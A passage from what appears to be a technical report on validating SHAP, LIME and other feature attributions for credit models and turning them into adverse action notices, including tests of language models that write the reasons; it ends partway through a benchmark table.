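If the reasons change, both lists can still be correct, because each compares the applicant with a different group. The test identifies applicants for whom the lender needs to justify its choice of group, but it doesn't show which group is right. The test is also easy to pass if the groups are too similar. For example, swapping one random sample of approved applicants for another mostly tests sampling error.

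Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, compared two starting points for integrated gradients on small neural networks. Starting from the lowest value of every input generally predicted the model's response to changes better than starting from the average. They note that a user could not know this in advance. AlMarri and colleagues did not run this test on their language models.

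### Comparing methods

Validators can also compare two attribution methods on the same decision. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

SHAP divides the difference between the applicant's model output and a reference output among the input features, while LIME describes how the model behaves on inputs close to the applicant's. The two can therefore give different figures for the same decision, and their disagreement does not show that either is wrong.

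Agreement between methods can also mislead. KernelSHAP and random-order sampling both estimate Shapley values, so validators who find that they agree have checked only the arithmetic. Comparing an estimate with an exact calculation of the same quantity is most informative, because any difference is an error.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared the SHAP program's rankings of inputs with those from exact Shapley values, using small models with 6 to 10 yes-or-no inputs. The rankings matched in only 3.5% of 3,200 cases. In about 70% of cases, SHAP put more than four pairs of inputs in the wrong order (ten inputs form 45 pairs). Ties may explain part of this, because when two inputs have equal exact values, a tiny error decides their order.

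A lender could run the same check on a transformer by grouping the contents of an application into eight units, few enough to make an exact calculation practical. Existing studies of language models, such as those by Huang and Chan, compared attention with gradients on text and found that neither was consistently better.

### Removing the top-ranked inputs

If a ranking is faithful, removing the top-ranked inputs should change the score more than removing the same number of inputs at random. The random comparison is needed because removing any inputs may change the score.

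This test can be circular. Separating one term from the Shapley formula gives

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\bigl[v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})\bigr]+\text{terms for smaller groups}.$$

The test measures the bracketed term, which is the change in the score after removing input $i$ from the full application. If the test and the attribution fill in missing inputs the same way, the test compares the attribution with a quantity used to compute it. Any flaw in how inputs are removed then affects both the test and the attribution.

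In the earlier income example, deleting the field made an $18,000 income look helpful, while substituting $45,000 made it look harmful. If the attribution and the test both delete the field, they will agree, and the validators won't learn that the applicant's low income counted against them relative to an income of $45,000.

Validators can avoid this circularity by removing inputs in a different way from the attribution method, preferably one that matches the reason given in the notice. To test "insufficient income", for example, they would replace the applicant's income with the incomes of approved applicants. A failure is then harder to interpret, because the test and the attribution may measure different things even if the attribution is correct. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests of one Llama model, changing only the removal method, from deletion to replacement, turned a pass into a failure.

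Removing inputs one at a time can also mislead when the inputs overlap. If one missed payment has the same effect on the model's output as three, removing one of the three changes nothing, and the test would wrongly reject an attribution that gave each of them a share. Validators should remove such inputs together.

Some researchers retrain the model after each removal so that it never has to score an incomplete application. The result then describes the retrained model, not the original, as in Capital One's test of customer visits. Researchers have run removal tests on many transformers, but mostly with reviews and other general text.

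### Randomising the model

Validators can replace a model's trained weights with random numbers and recalculate the attributions. If the ranking of input features barely changes, it didn't depend on what the model had learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test for image classifiers in 2018 and found that some popular methods failed it.

The test could expose the recency effect in Davoodabadi and Shakeri's credit model, whose attention has a built-in penalty for older transactions. Even if the model's other weights were random, its attention would tend to favour recent transactions.

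Shapley values usually pass this test because they depend on the model's outputs, which change when the model is randomised. Passing is therefore weak evidence that the reasons are right. A partial failure can also be harmless. In a linear model, a feature's attribution is its weight multiplied by the applicant's distance from the reference, so extremely high utilisation gets a large attribution under most weights, including random ones.

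Boosted trees have no weights to randomise in this way, but a lender can retrain them on shuffled repayment outcomes. A lender that rents a language model can't randomise its weights or retrain it on shuffled outcomes. It isn't clear whether anyone has run this test on a transformer that makes credit decisions.

### Synthetic data with known drivers

The final test uses artificial applicants whose default risk depends on inputs the researchers chose. An explanation method should rank those inputs as important. SUERF's *Should we trust the credit decisions provided by machine learning models* describes this approach. Unlike a repeat run, it tests accuracy as well as consistency.

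The researchers know which features drive the data, but the model may have learned to use different ones. Suppose default depends only on income, and rent rises almost exactly in line with income. A model could predict default well using rent alone, and an attribution that credited rent would fail the test even though it described the model correctly.

The same problem arose in Leemann and colleagues' experiment with repeated words, because the transformers had not learned the additive rule behind the data. Validators should therefore first check that the model's outputs match the known formula on new cases.

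All of these tests provide weaker evidence when a model's supplier has something to hide, because the supplier can make attributions conceal the model's reliance on an input.

### What attributions reveal about changes to an application

Even a perfectly calculated attribution may not show what would happen if an applicant's data changed. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for any method that is complete and linear, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score, and linear if it treats each input separately when the score is a sum of separate effects.

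Three invented models with one input illustrate the problem. The applicant has 60% card utilisation and the reference is 30%.

| Model | Risk at 30% | Risk at 55% | Risk at 60% | Attribution | Effect of cutting utilisation to 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 22.5% | 25% | +15 | −2.5 |
| B | 10% | 27.5% | 25% | +15 | +2.5 |
| C | 25% | 22.5% | 25% | 0 | −2.5 |

Models A and B have the same attribution, but paying down the card helps under A and hurts under B. Models A and C respond identically to a small payment but have different attributions.

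Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this holds generally. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution value, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model that has both. So no rule for reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise or lower the score.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary around the applicant's value, with part of the reference group outside that range. It also assumes that the class of models includes simple functions made of straight-line pieces, which neural networks of moderate size can represent. The theorem does not cover yes-or-no fields, but Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would extend to inputs with more than a few distinct values.

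Trained models might behave better than the ones in the proof, and Bilodeau and colleagues tested this in two ways. The first test used curves of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. For certain reference groups, between 25% and 50% of attributions had the wrong sign for predicting the effect of a small change.

The experiments used small neural networks, none of them transformers, with ten trained on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably.

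Another reply is that Shapley values are not meant to answer the question the theorem concerns. In the table, +15 is the correct difference from the reference for both A and B. This comparison with the reference can support a US notice, which lists the factors that counted against the applicant, but not advice such as "lower your card balance to improve your chances".

The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove can detect whether a smooth model responds to sufficiently small changes. It is therefore narrower than Sarpong and Commey suggest when they describe it as showing that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable.

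Their alternative is to query the model repeatedly. If the score cannot change faster than $L$ times the change in an input, then $n$ random queries within a distance $\delta$ detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five queries give a 92% chance of detection for one input. Testing ten inputs together takes about 20,000 queries. A lender that wants to test a specific change, such as utilisation at 55%, needs only one more model call to score the changed application.

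### Credit for inputs that could not have changed the decision

Huang and Marques-Silva object that Shapley values can assign importance to irrelevant inputs. One of their examples translates into a lending rule. The model approves an applicant who has a credit file if the file is clean, and an applicant who has no file if their income is verified.

Consider an applicant with a blemished file and a verified income. The model refuses, and the first two facts guarantee the refusal whatever the income. But if all eight combinations of inputs are equally common in the reference group, the Shapley values for approval are:

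| Input | Applicant | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Has a credit file | Yes | −1/4 |
| File is clean | No | −3/8 |
| Income is verified | Yes | +1/8 |

Verified income gets 1/8 because it would help if the other two inputs were unknown. Huang and Marques-Silva call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs that guarantees the decision, and income belongs to no such set here.

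Among all 65,536 yes-or-no rules with four yes-or-no inputs, 99.67% give an irrelevant input a nonzero Shapley value in at least one of their 16 possible cases, and 61.72% rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one in at least one case. The wrong ranking occurred in at most 10% of individual cases, but in six models built from datasets, the share of affected cases ranged from 3% to 59%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that rules with these faults exist for any number of inputs.

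The results assume yes-or-no inputs, equally likely combinations and this definition of relevance. A defender of Shapley values can reply that income does affect the model's decisions for people without a credit file, so Shapley's condition about inputs that never change the output doesn't apply. The Shapley value is an input's average effect over groups of known inputs, while relevance concerns which inputs guarantee this applicant's result.

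The objection is partly valid for an adverse action notice, because income could not have affected this applicant's refusal with the other two facts unchanged. The harm is smaller if the lender lists only inputs that counted against the applicant, since income has a positive value and would be left out. But an irrelevant input can also count towards refusal, and the lender would then list it.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) extends the criticism to models that output numbers. In its example, the output is 1 whenever the first input is 1. If the first input is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when the second is 0. When both inputs are 1, changing only the second doesn't change the output, but the second gets a Shapley value of 0.25. The first gets zero because its effect is +0.25 when the second is unknown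 and −0.25 when it is known, and these cancel.

Létoffé and colleagues attribute the fault to SHAP's function $v(S)$ and keep Shapley's formula. They propose basing $v(S)$ on whether the inputs in $S$ are enough to guarantee the prediction. If $v(S)$ is 1 when they are and 0 otherwise, the first input gets an attribution of 1 and the second gets 0.

This correction takes a lot of computation. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of models, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Relevance is easy to determine for a single decision tree, but a transformer is far more complex. A transformer's score may also change slightly with every input, so the lender would have to decide how large a change counts. Validators can still catch simple cases by changing each field in the notice and checking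 whether the applicant's score changes.

### Rare defaults and cost-sensitive training

Studies of credit data show that attributions also depend on how the lender trains the model. In *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2023) trained random forest and XGBoost models on UK mortgage data from 2016 to 2020, making defaults progressively rarer. LIME and SHAP explanations became less stable as the imbalance grew, and two public credit datasets gave similar results.

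Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025), in *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, extended this work to logistic regression and neural networks, but not to transformers. They used four datasets with between 1,000 and 112,915 loans and natural default rates from 6.74% to 30%. For each artificial default rate between 1% and 30%, they drew 25 training samples of the same size and retrained the models. They then compared the importance of the inputs using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) and how far the input rankings agreed.

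Retraining changes the model as well as the explanation, so each of the 25 explanations could be faithful to its own model even though they differ. A sample of 1,000 loans contains 300 defaulters at a 30% default rate. At 1% it contains only 10, so a few unusual borrowers can alter what the model learns. This instability matters to a lender that retrains regularly, because similar applicants could get different reasons after each update.

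Ballegeer and colleagues also tested cost-sensitive models, which train on the financial cost of each mistake. They set the cost of lending to a defaulter at 75% of the loan. These models saved money, but their SHAP and LIME explanations were significantly less stable than those of the ordinary versions, especially when defaults were rare.

The cost formula suggests a reason. If $p$ is the true risk, $s$ is the model's output, $C_d$ is the cost of lending to a defaulter and $C_r$ is the cost of refusing a good borrower, the expected cost is

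$$p(1-s)C_d+(1-p)\,s\,C_r.$$

This is a straight line in $s$, so its lowest point is at 0 or 1. For a $10,000 loan with $C_d=\$7{,}500$ and, for illustration, $C_r=\$500$, approving at a 6% risk costs $450 on average and refusing costs $470, so the best output is 0. At a 7% risk, approving costs $525 and refusing costs $465, so the best output is 1. Ordinary training would aim for outputs of 0.06 and 0.07. Small differences between training samples could therefore cause large jumps in a cost-sensitive model's scores, and in the attributions that divide those scores among the inputs.

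Three of the four cost-sensitive models minimise this cost directly. The fourth, a random forest, uses costs to choose its splits. A lender can avoid the problem by training an ordinary model of default and accounting for costs when it sets the cut-off, which leaves the attributions of the score unchanged.

Accuracy does not reveal this instability. *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* (2025) tested SHAP on synthetic and real credit data and concluded that predictive performance alone is not enough to judge a model's reliability.

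### Models that agree on the decision but not on the reasons

Explanations of the same decision can also differ between kinds of model. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, two of which concerned credit applications. The study compared SHAP rankings only for cases where all five models made the same yes-or-no prediction, an average of 68.3% of test cases. This gave 93,510 pairwise comparisons between models.

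In 35.4% of pairs, the rank correlation was below 0.5, which the paper counts as substantial disagreement. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression. In 76.8% of pairs, at least one of the top three inputs, which are the most likely to appear in a notice, differed.

Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model determines the explanation. But models that agree on yes or no can be different functions, as these two invented credit models show:

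| Applicant | Model A, uses only utilisation | Model B, uses only missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 10% | 10% |
| Both problems | 40% | 40% |
| High utilisation only | 40% | 10% |
| Missed payment only | 10% | 40% |

The models predict the same risk for an applicant with both problems. With a 10% reference, A's attribution gives 30 points to utilisation, while B's gives 30 to the missed payment. Both attributions are faithful, and the other two rows show why they differ.

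The study's results show that the choice of model affects the reasons, but they don't show that SHAP described any of the models incorrectly. One step in the study's proof relies on the fact that SHAP values depend only on the model's outputs and the distribution of the data, so if two models were the same function and the calculations were exact, their attributions would match. The paper also defines equivalent models as those that agree on every case in a dataset, but the five models disagreed on nearly a third of test cases.

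Such differences are more likely when inputs are related, because a model can use one in place of another. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) shows that models with similar predictions can have very different marginal Shapley values when inputs are dependent, and that grouping those inputs makes explanations more stable. If a lender grouped utilisation and missed payments as "problems with existing credit", the group would get 30 points in both invented models.

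Part of the measured gap may also come from how the attributions were calculated. Thackshanaramana used the exact tree algorithm for the tree models and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, so the explanation method changed along with the type of model. With LIME for both types on five datasets, the gap between the average correlations fell from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana attributes this drop to LIME's linear approximations, but using a single method could also explain some of it.

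Another experiment compared XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds. Their explanations correlated perfectly, which the paper presents as proof that random variation in training explains none of the gap. However, XGBoost's default settings don't sample rows or columns at random, so the two models were probably identical.

The only neural networks in Thackshanaramana's main comparison of model types were small and fully connected. Two such networks disagreed substantially in 34.4% of comparisons, two tree models in 10.0%, and a neural network and a tree model in 48.8%. Thackshanaramana leaves transformers and language models as an open question.

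The paper also proposes a reliability score, the average rank correlation between several models' explanations of the same case. When the score for four models was above 0.7, a fifth agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the score was below 0.5. The cut-offs came from the same datasets as these results, so they may not work as well on other data. The paper's worked example also appears to contain an error, since the weights it lists for two models imply a correlation of about 0.7, not the reported 0.30.

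Models A and B would get a low score even though both attributions are exact, so a low score doesn't mean that a reason is false. The score is more useful before a lender chooses a model, when the lender can use it to identify applicants whose reasons depend heavily on that choice. Once the lender has made a decision, Regulation B requires the reasons for that decision, so the notice has to give the reasons from the model the lender used, even if every other model would have ranked the inputs differently.

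## Turning attributions into written reasons

Even a faithful and stable attribution is only a list of signed numbers. To write an adverse action notice, the lender groups inputs that describe the same problem, ranks the groups, decides how many to state, puts them into words and checks the wording. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a false reason even when the attribution is correct.

### Grouping and ranking

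*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* simulates the first steps of turning attributions into written reasons for refused applicants. It uses a boosted-tree model, but a lender can treat a transformer's attributions in the same way. The simulation sorts the inputs into six groups. Card balance, credit limit and utilisation go together because utilisation is the balance divided by the limit.

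The simulation then uses Baseline Shapley, an existing method that *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) applied to credit refusals. The method fills in missing groups with the data of one reference applicant at a time. Six groups form 64 combinations, so comparing one applicant with 50 reference applicants takes 3,200 model runs. As with the two loan grades earlier, the lender has to calculate a group's value directly instead of adding up the values of its fields.

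One simulated applicant had an account at least 90 days past due, used 53% of a card limit of about $31,000, and had an oldest account 294 months old. The simulation compared this applicant with two sets of people who had only just passed. One was a random sample, and the other contained the people whom the trees treated most like the applicant. The attributions, in log-odds of default, were:

| Group of inputs | Random sample | Most similar people |
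|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Card borrowing | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Age of credit file | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Recent applications for credit | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Instalment loans | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public records | −0.13 | 0.00 |

The similar people had all made late payments too, so late payments explained less of the difference. Their average utilisation was only 27%, so card borrowing explained more. This applicant is an extreme case, chosen because the change was large, but switching between the two comparison groups changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants in the simulation. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%. Both groups were just on the approved side of the cut-off, so a lender that follows the corresponding method in the commentary on Regulation B still has to decide which group to use.

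The lender should rank the groups by signed value and drop those that lowered the risk. If it ranked them by absolute size, the top four in the random-sample column would include recent applications for credit, which counted in the applicant's favour. Percentages of the total can also confuse readers. Late payments contributed 1.87 to a total gap of 1.76, or 106%, because the applicant's strengths reduced the total.

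### How many reasons to give

Limiting the reasons to four usually leaves out part of the attribution. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) calculated attributions for a model trained on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. On average, an applicant's four largest attributions made up 72.3% of the total magnitude of all the attributions, and it typically took six to reach 80%.

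A lender can set a rule in advance, such as giving as reasons up to four groups that each supply at least 10% of the total increase in risk. Under this rule, the simulated applicant's reasons would be late payments and age of file in the random-sample column, and card borrowing and late payments in the other column. The 10% figure is only an illustration, and a lender would have to show that its rule does not omit a principal reason. If the fourth and fifth groups differ by less than the sampling error, the lender needs more model runs to choose between them.

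### Choosing the words

An attribution for a group of fields does not identify which field caused the problem. "Card borrowing" could mean a high balance, a low limit or high utilisation. The simulated applicant's balance was $16,229, about twice the average of $8,089 for similar people, but their limits were almost the same. "High use of available credit" is therefore a better description than "credit limit too low".

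The age of the credit file is harder to describe. This applicant's oldest account was 294 months old, compared with an average of 81 months in the random sample. The researchers had built the simulated risk formula so that a young file lowers the risk when utilisation is high, so the applicant's long history counted against them. A lender with one standard sentence for each group would probably write "credit history too short", which would be false even though the attribution is correct. In a real model, validators should check whether a pattern like this makes sense before the lender tries to word it.

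Some inputs summarise others. In Pratama and Tseng's model, the loan grade had the second-largest average attribution, while a record of a previous default ranked 16th of 17 inputs. They explain that the grade already reflects the borrower's credit history, so the default record added little to the model's predictions. A notice based on these attributions might omit a previous default that had lowered the applicant's grade. The lender would have to trace the grade back to the facts behind it, which may require a second attribution for the grading system.

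### Using a language model to write the reasons

Some researchers give the shortlist to a language model and prompt it to write the explanation. The language model is describing another model's decision, so it has no access to the computation behind it.

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 LendingClub loans. They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model to predict default, then ranked the 24 input fields for each loan. When they gave the language models the ranking and told them to copy it, 2,999 of 3,000 outputs were perfect. In the remaining output, Claude changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months", which would have been false in a notice. This result is weak evidence that a language model can write the reasons, because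 the task involved no sentences or directions of effect and a simple program could have copied the list without error.

Geng and colleagues then withheld the ranking. The language models received the borrower's data and the predicted default probability, and had to name the four most important fields. In some runs they also saw two other loans with the correct answers. The table gives the average share of the four fields that matched the reference ranking:

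| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.199 | 0.515 | 0.214 | 0.383 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.064 | 0.415 | 0.233 | 0.321 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.067 | 0.182 | 0.102 | 0.204 |

Picking four of the 24 fields at random would give an average score of 4/24, or 0.167. Half of the scores without examples are well below that, so these language models must have systematically favoured fields that the reference ranking placed low.

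For logistic regression, the reference ranking may account for some of the language model's apparent errors. Geng and colleagues multiplied each coefficient by the borrower's value without first subtracting the average value. Suppose the coefficient for a credit score is −0.01 per point and the average score is 715. A borrower with a score of 700 gets −0.01 × 700 = −7, which would put the credit score at or near the top of the ranking for almost everyone. Measured against the average borrower, the contribution is −0.01 × (700 − 715) = +0.15, which is small and has the opposite sign. A language model that left out this borrower's credit score would be marked wrong even though its answer was sensible.

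The large gains from two examples fit this account, because a ranking that changes little between borrowers is easy to imitate. But Gemini was also below chance for XGBoost, where the SHAP values do subtract a reference, so the missing average can't fully explain the results. Overlapping fields may also have contributed, since the data list the borrower's highest and lowest credit scores separately, and these can fill two of the top four places.

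The main problem is that the language models had no access to the credit model, and a better reference ranking would not solve it. Two credit models can give the same probability for different reasons, so an unaided language model has to guess the reasons from general knowledge about lending. Even with two examples, GPT-4-turbo named all four fields correctly for only 13 of 500 loans under logistic regression and 3 of 500 under XGBoost.

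### A direction check on the finished text

Pratama and Tseng used a language model to turn attributions into full sentences. They averaged SHAP and LIME values and gave the four largest, with their signs, to Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. The prompt also contained the applicant's full profile and lists of the fields that mattered most across all applicants.

They audited one case in detail. A 34-year-old renter with an income of $92,000 had asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the credit model put the default risk at 94%. Phi-2 attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income, home ownership status and venture purpose. Comparing the text with the attributions gives:

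| Factor | Direction in the text | Attribution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home ownership status | Raised risk | Positive | Correct |
| Venture purpose | Raised risk | −0.072 | Reversed |
| Income | Raised risk | −0.057 | Reversed |
| Age | Raised risk | −0.009 | Reversed |
| Loan amount | Not mentioned | +0.330 | Largest factor missing |

Pratama and Tseng propose checking that a text names only factors the lender supplied, gives each factor a direction that matches the sign of its attribution, and includes the factor with the largest attribution. This text fails all three checks. They recommend that the lender send a fixed template whenever a text fails.

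The comparison is easy to automate, but a program first has to extract the claims from the prose. A sentence such as "your income did not offset the size of the loan" doesn't make clear whether income counted for or against the applicant. The lender can require the language model to return a field name and a direction with each sentence, or to choose from sentences the lender has already approved. It can also use a second language model as a checker. In December 2024, MIT News described a system in which one language model turns SHAP values into a narrative and another grades it for accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. One of the researchers said that a language model often avoids mistakes when checking a task, even if it makes them when doing the task. A lender would still have to measure how many reversed directions the checker misses.

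A fourth check should compare the applicant's value with the reference group's, because a reason can match the sign of its attribution and still be false. "Credit history too short" would pass the other three checks for the simulated applicant with the 294-month file, because the attribution for file age was positive. That reason can be true only if the applicant's history is shorter than the reference group's.

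One audited case is too few to estimate a failure rate, and Phi-2 is a small model from 2023. The prompt also made errors more likely. It mixed strengths with weaknesses, although only weaknesses belong in a refusal notice. Age was not among the four supplied factors, so Phi-2 had no direction to copy for it. At most two of the three reversals therefore contradicted the supplied signs. The attributions also treated "rents" and "owns" as separate fields that both raised this renter's risk. The "owns" field raised it because the applicant did not own a home, but a label such as "home ownership: own, increases risk" suggests that the applicant did. A lender could avoid these problems by supplying only the groups that raised the risk, with clear labels and no extra profile data.

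Pratama and Tseng also blame unstable attributions. Income's attribution had the same sign for only 53 of 100 applicants, which they compare to a coin flip. But some variation in sign is expected, because some people earn more than the reference group and others less. Suppose a model subtracts 0.02 from the log-odds for each $1,000 of income, and the reference average is $60,000. Someone earning $92,000 gets an income attribution of −0.64, and someone earning $40,000 gets +0.40. Both values are exact, and if half the applicants earn more than $60,000 and half earn less, each sign occurs half the time. To find out whether the sign is reliable, the lender has to repeat the calculation for the same applicant.

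Newer and larger models also make mistakes about the direction of a factor's effect. *Communicating Credit Risk with Large Language Models* (Zandi, Kostesku and colleagues, 2026) used US mortgage data from Freddie Mac and three language models: a fine-tuned Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, a fine-tuned DeepSeek R1 with 70 billion, and Gemini 2.5 without fine-tuning. The models' texts reliably named the influential factors but were less reliable about whether those factors raised or lowered the risk.

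Zandi and colleagues compared explanations of an XGBoost model, a neural network that uses links between loans, and a combination of the two. How well the text matched the evidence varied more with the credit model being explained than with the language model writing the text. The explanation method changed along with the credit model, so the result does not separate their effects. Still, it suggests that a lender should improve the evidence it gives the language model before paying for a larger one.

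### What the applicant could change

Applicants may read a list of reasons as advice, but the factor with the largest attribution isn't always the one to change. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a default risk above 20%. An applicant's risk is 24%, compared with a reference of 10%. A short credit history contributes 9 percentage points of the difference, and card utilisation of 80% contributes 5. The applicant can't lengthen the history today, but can reduce utilisation. If the model is linear and the reference utilisation is 30%, each 10 points of utilisation add one percentage point of risk, so cutting utilisation to 40% would be enough for approval, even though that is still above the reference.

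*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) calls explanations "reasons without recourse" when they highlight features that the applicant cannot change, or could change without ever reaching approval. In its experiments with consumer-finance data, standard attribution methods produced such explanations. It proposes scoring each feature by how its possible changes would affect the decision, and highlighting the highest-scoring features.

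A counterfactual explanation, the form that the EU's Court of Justice suggested, gives a specific change that would reverse the decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this approach in 2017. If $x$ is the applicant's data, $f$ the predicted risk and $c$ the cut-off, the lender searches for new data $x'$ that solve

$$\min_{x'}\ \text{cost}(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\le c,\quad x'\in A(x).$$

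$A(x)$ is the set of changes this applicant could make, and the cost measures how hard each change is. Unlike a Shapley value, the answer depends on the cut-off and needs no reference group, but the lender has to define the cost and the possible changes.

Without $A(x)$, the search can return useless advice. For the invented applicant in the first section, the only single change that reverses the refusal is removing the missed payment, which the applicant can't do unless the record is wrong. If nothing else can change, the lender should tell the applicant that no immediate step would be enough.

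The same restriction applies to a transformer that reads an account history. The applicant can't delete past events, so the lender builds a useful counterfactual by adding plausible future ones, such as six months of on-time payments, and scoring the longer history. With a language model, the lender has to change related fields together, for example by lowering utilisation when it lowers the balance. If the model's answers vary between runs, the lender should also score the changed application several times.

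A counterfactual can't replace the principal reasons in a US notice. The short credit history contributed most to the refusal in the example, so the notice has to include it even though the applicant can't act on it. The lender could give the change in utilisation separately as advice. It should explain that making the change doesn't guarantee approval, since the applicant's other data, the model or the cut-off may change before the next application.

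### How readers use explanations

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority tested how well people use different kinds of credit explanation (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025, *Credit where credit is due*). It randomly assigned 8,860 UK adults to one of four kinds. Each person imagined being the applicant in five decisions and earned money for correctly choosing whether to accept or challenge each one. One approval and one refusal were correct. The other three refusals were wrong because the algorithm had used incorrect data, relied too heavily on one feature or ignored relevant information.

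The control group saw all the data available to the algorithm, with their sources and the averages for past applicants. A second group saw only the features that the algorithm used, with their importance and direction. The other groups saw a combination of the two, either with or without the exact decision rule. The table gives the control group's results and the differences from them in percentage points:

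| Outcome | All available data | Features used | Combination | Combination with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged incorrect data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged reliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged ignored information | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Correct over all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

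The list of features used is the explanation closest to an adverse action notice. It slightly helped people find incorrect data but made them less likely to challenge a poor rule. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the algorithm's logic checked whether it had been followed and gave less thought to whether it was sound. They note that the experiment was not designed to test this explanation. About 94% of people in every group accepted the correct refusal, so the control group was not simply challenging everything, but the experiment included only one such refusal.

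Which refusals counted as "wrong" also depended on the researchers' judgement. In one case, the algorithm refused someone with an income of £180,000 because of debt collection accounts, and some real lenders might do the same. The incorrect data was the only error that participants could check directly. The algorithm was a small decision tree, so the percentages may not apply to a transformer.

Nobody in the experiment saw the reasons alongside a complete list of the available data, because the combined explanations covered only the features the algorithm used. Refused applicants in Colorado will be able to compare the federal reasons with the data the AI used, so their results could differ from those of all four groups.

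People who saw more of the algorithm's logic felt more confident but judged the decisions less accurately. A lender that chooses its wording by asking customers which version they prefer could therefore choose a less useful one. The choice of reviewers also matters. When Zandi and colleagues had credit professionals and other people assess explanations on eight dimensions, the professionals demanded stronger evidence. The study did not measure whether an explanation helped a loan officer make a better decision. To test this, a lender could adapt the British experiment by giving its own officers case files with known errors and counting how many errors they catch with each version of the explanation.

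## Deciding when to use a model that needs no post-hoc explanation

A lender can avoid much of the work of estimating and testing attributions by using a model simple enough to read directly. On a scorecard that adds up points, anyone can see how many points the applicant lost on each factor. Whether a lender should use such a model depends on how much accuracy it would lose and whether the model can use the information the lender needs.

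### The argument for interpretable models

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for simple models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that an explanation matching a black box everywhere would be the model itself, so a simpler explanation has to be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of applicants is wrong for the other 10%. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its own calculation is the explanation. The meaning of "interpretable" varies by field. It can mean that a model uses few inputs, that it adds up their separate effects, or that its risk estimate never falls as debt rises.

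Rudin's argument works best against explanations that imitate the model, such as LIME's local linear model. An exact Shapley value does not imitate the model, so it can summarize it correctly. But it leaves out how the inputs combine, and Rudin also objects to explanations that omit too much to be useful.

Rudin disputes the belief that interpretable models are less accurate. When the data are a table of meaningful columns, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team find problems in the data, and fixing these brought significant improvements.

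Rudin suggests two rules for high-stakes decisions. One would ban a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well, which might rule out some commercial credit scores. The other, weaker rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A lender can follow the weaker rule voluntarily, although a good interpretable model may take more expertise to build.

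### How much accuracy a lender gives up

Researchers usually compare credit models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5. In their benchmark, Baesens and colleagues used datasets of 1,000 to 532,428 observations, with default rates from 6.7% to 40%. They tuned the conventional methods but left the tabular foundation models at their default settings. They also cut down some of the larger datasets to test the models on small samples and rare defaults.

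| Model | AUC, all 14 datasets | AUC, nine datasets cut to 750 observations | AUC, six datasets with defaults cut to 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (foundation model) | 0.764 | 0.700 | 0.718 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.750 | 0.677 | 0.683 |
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.673 | 0.689 |

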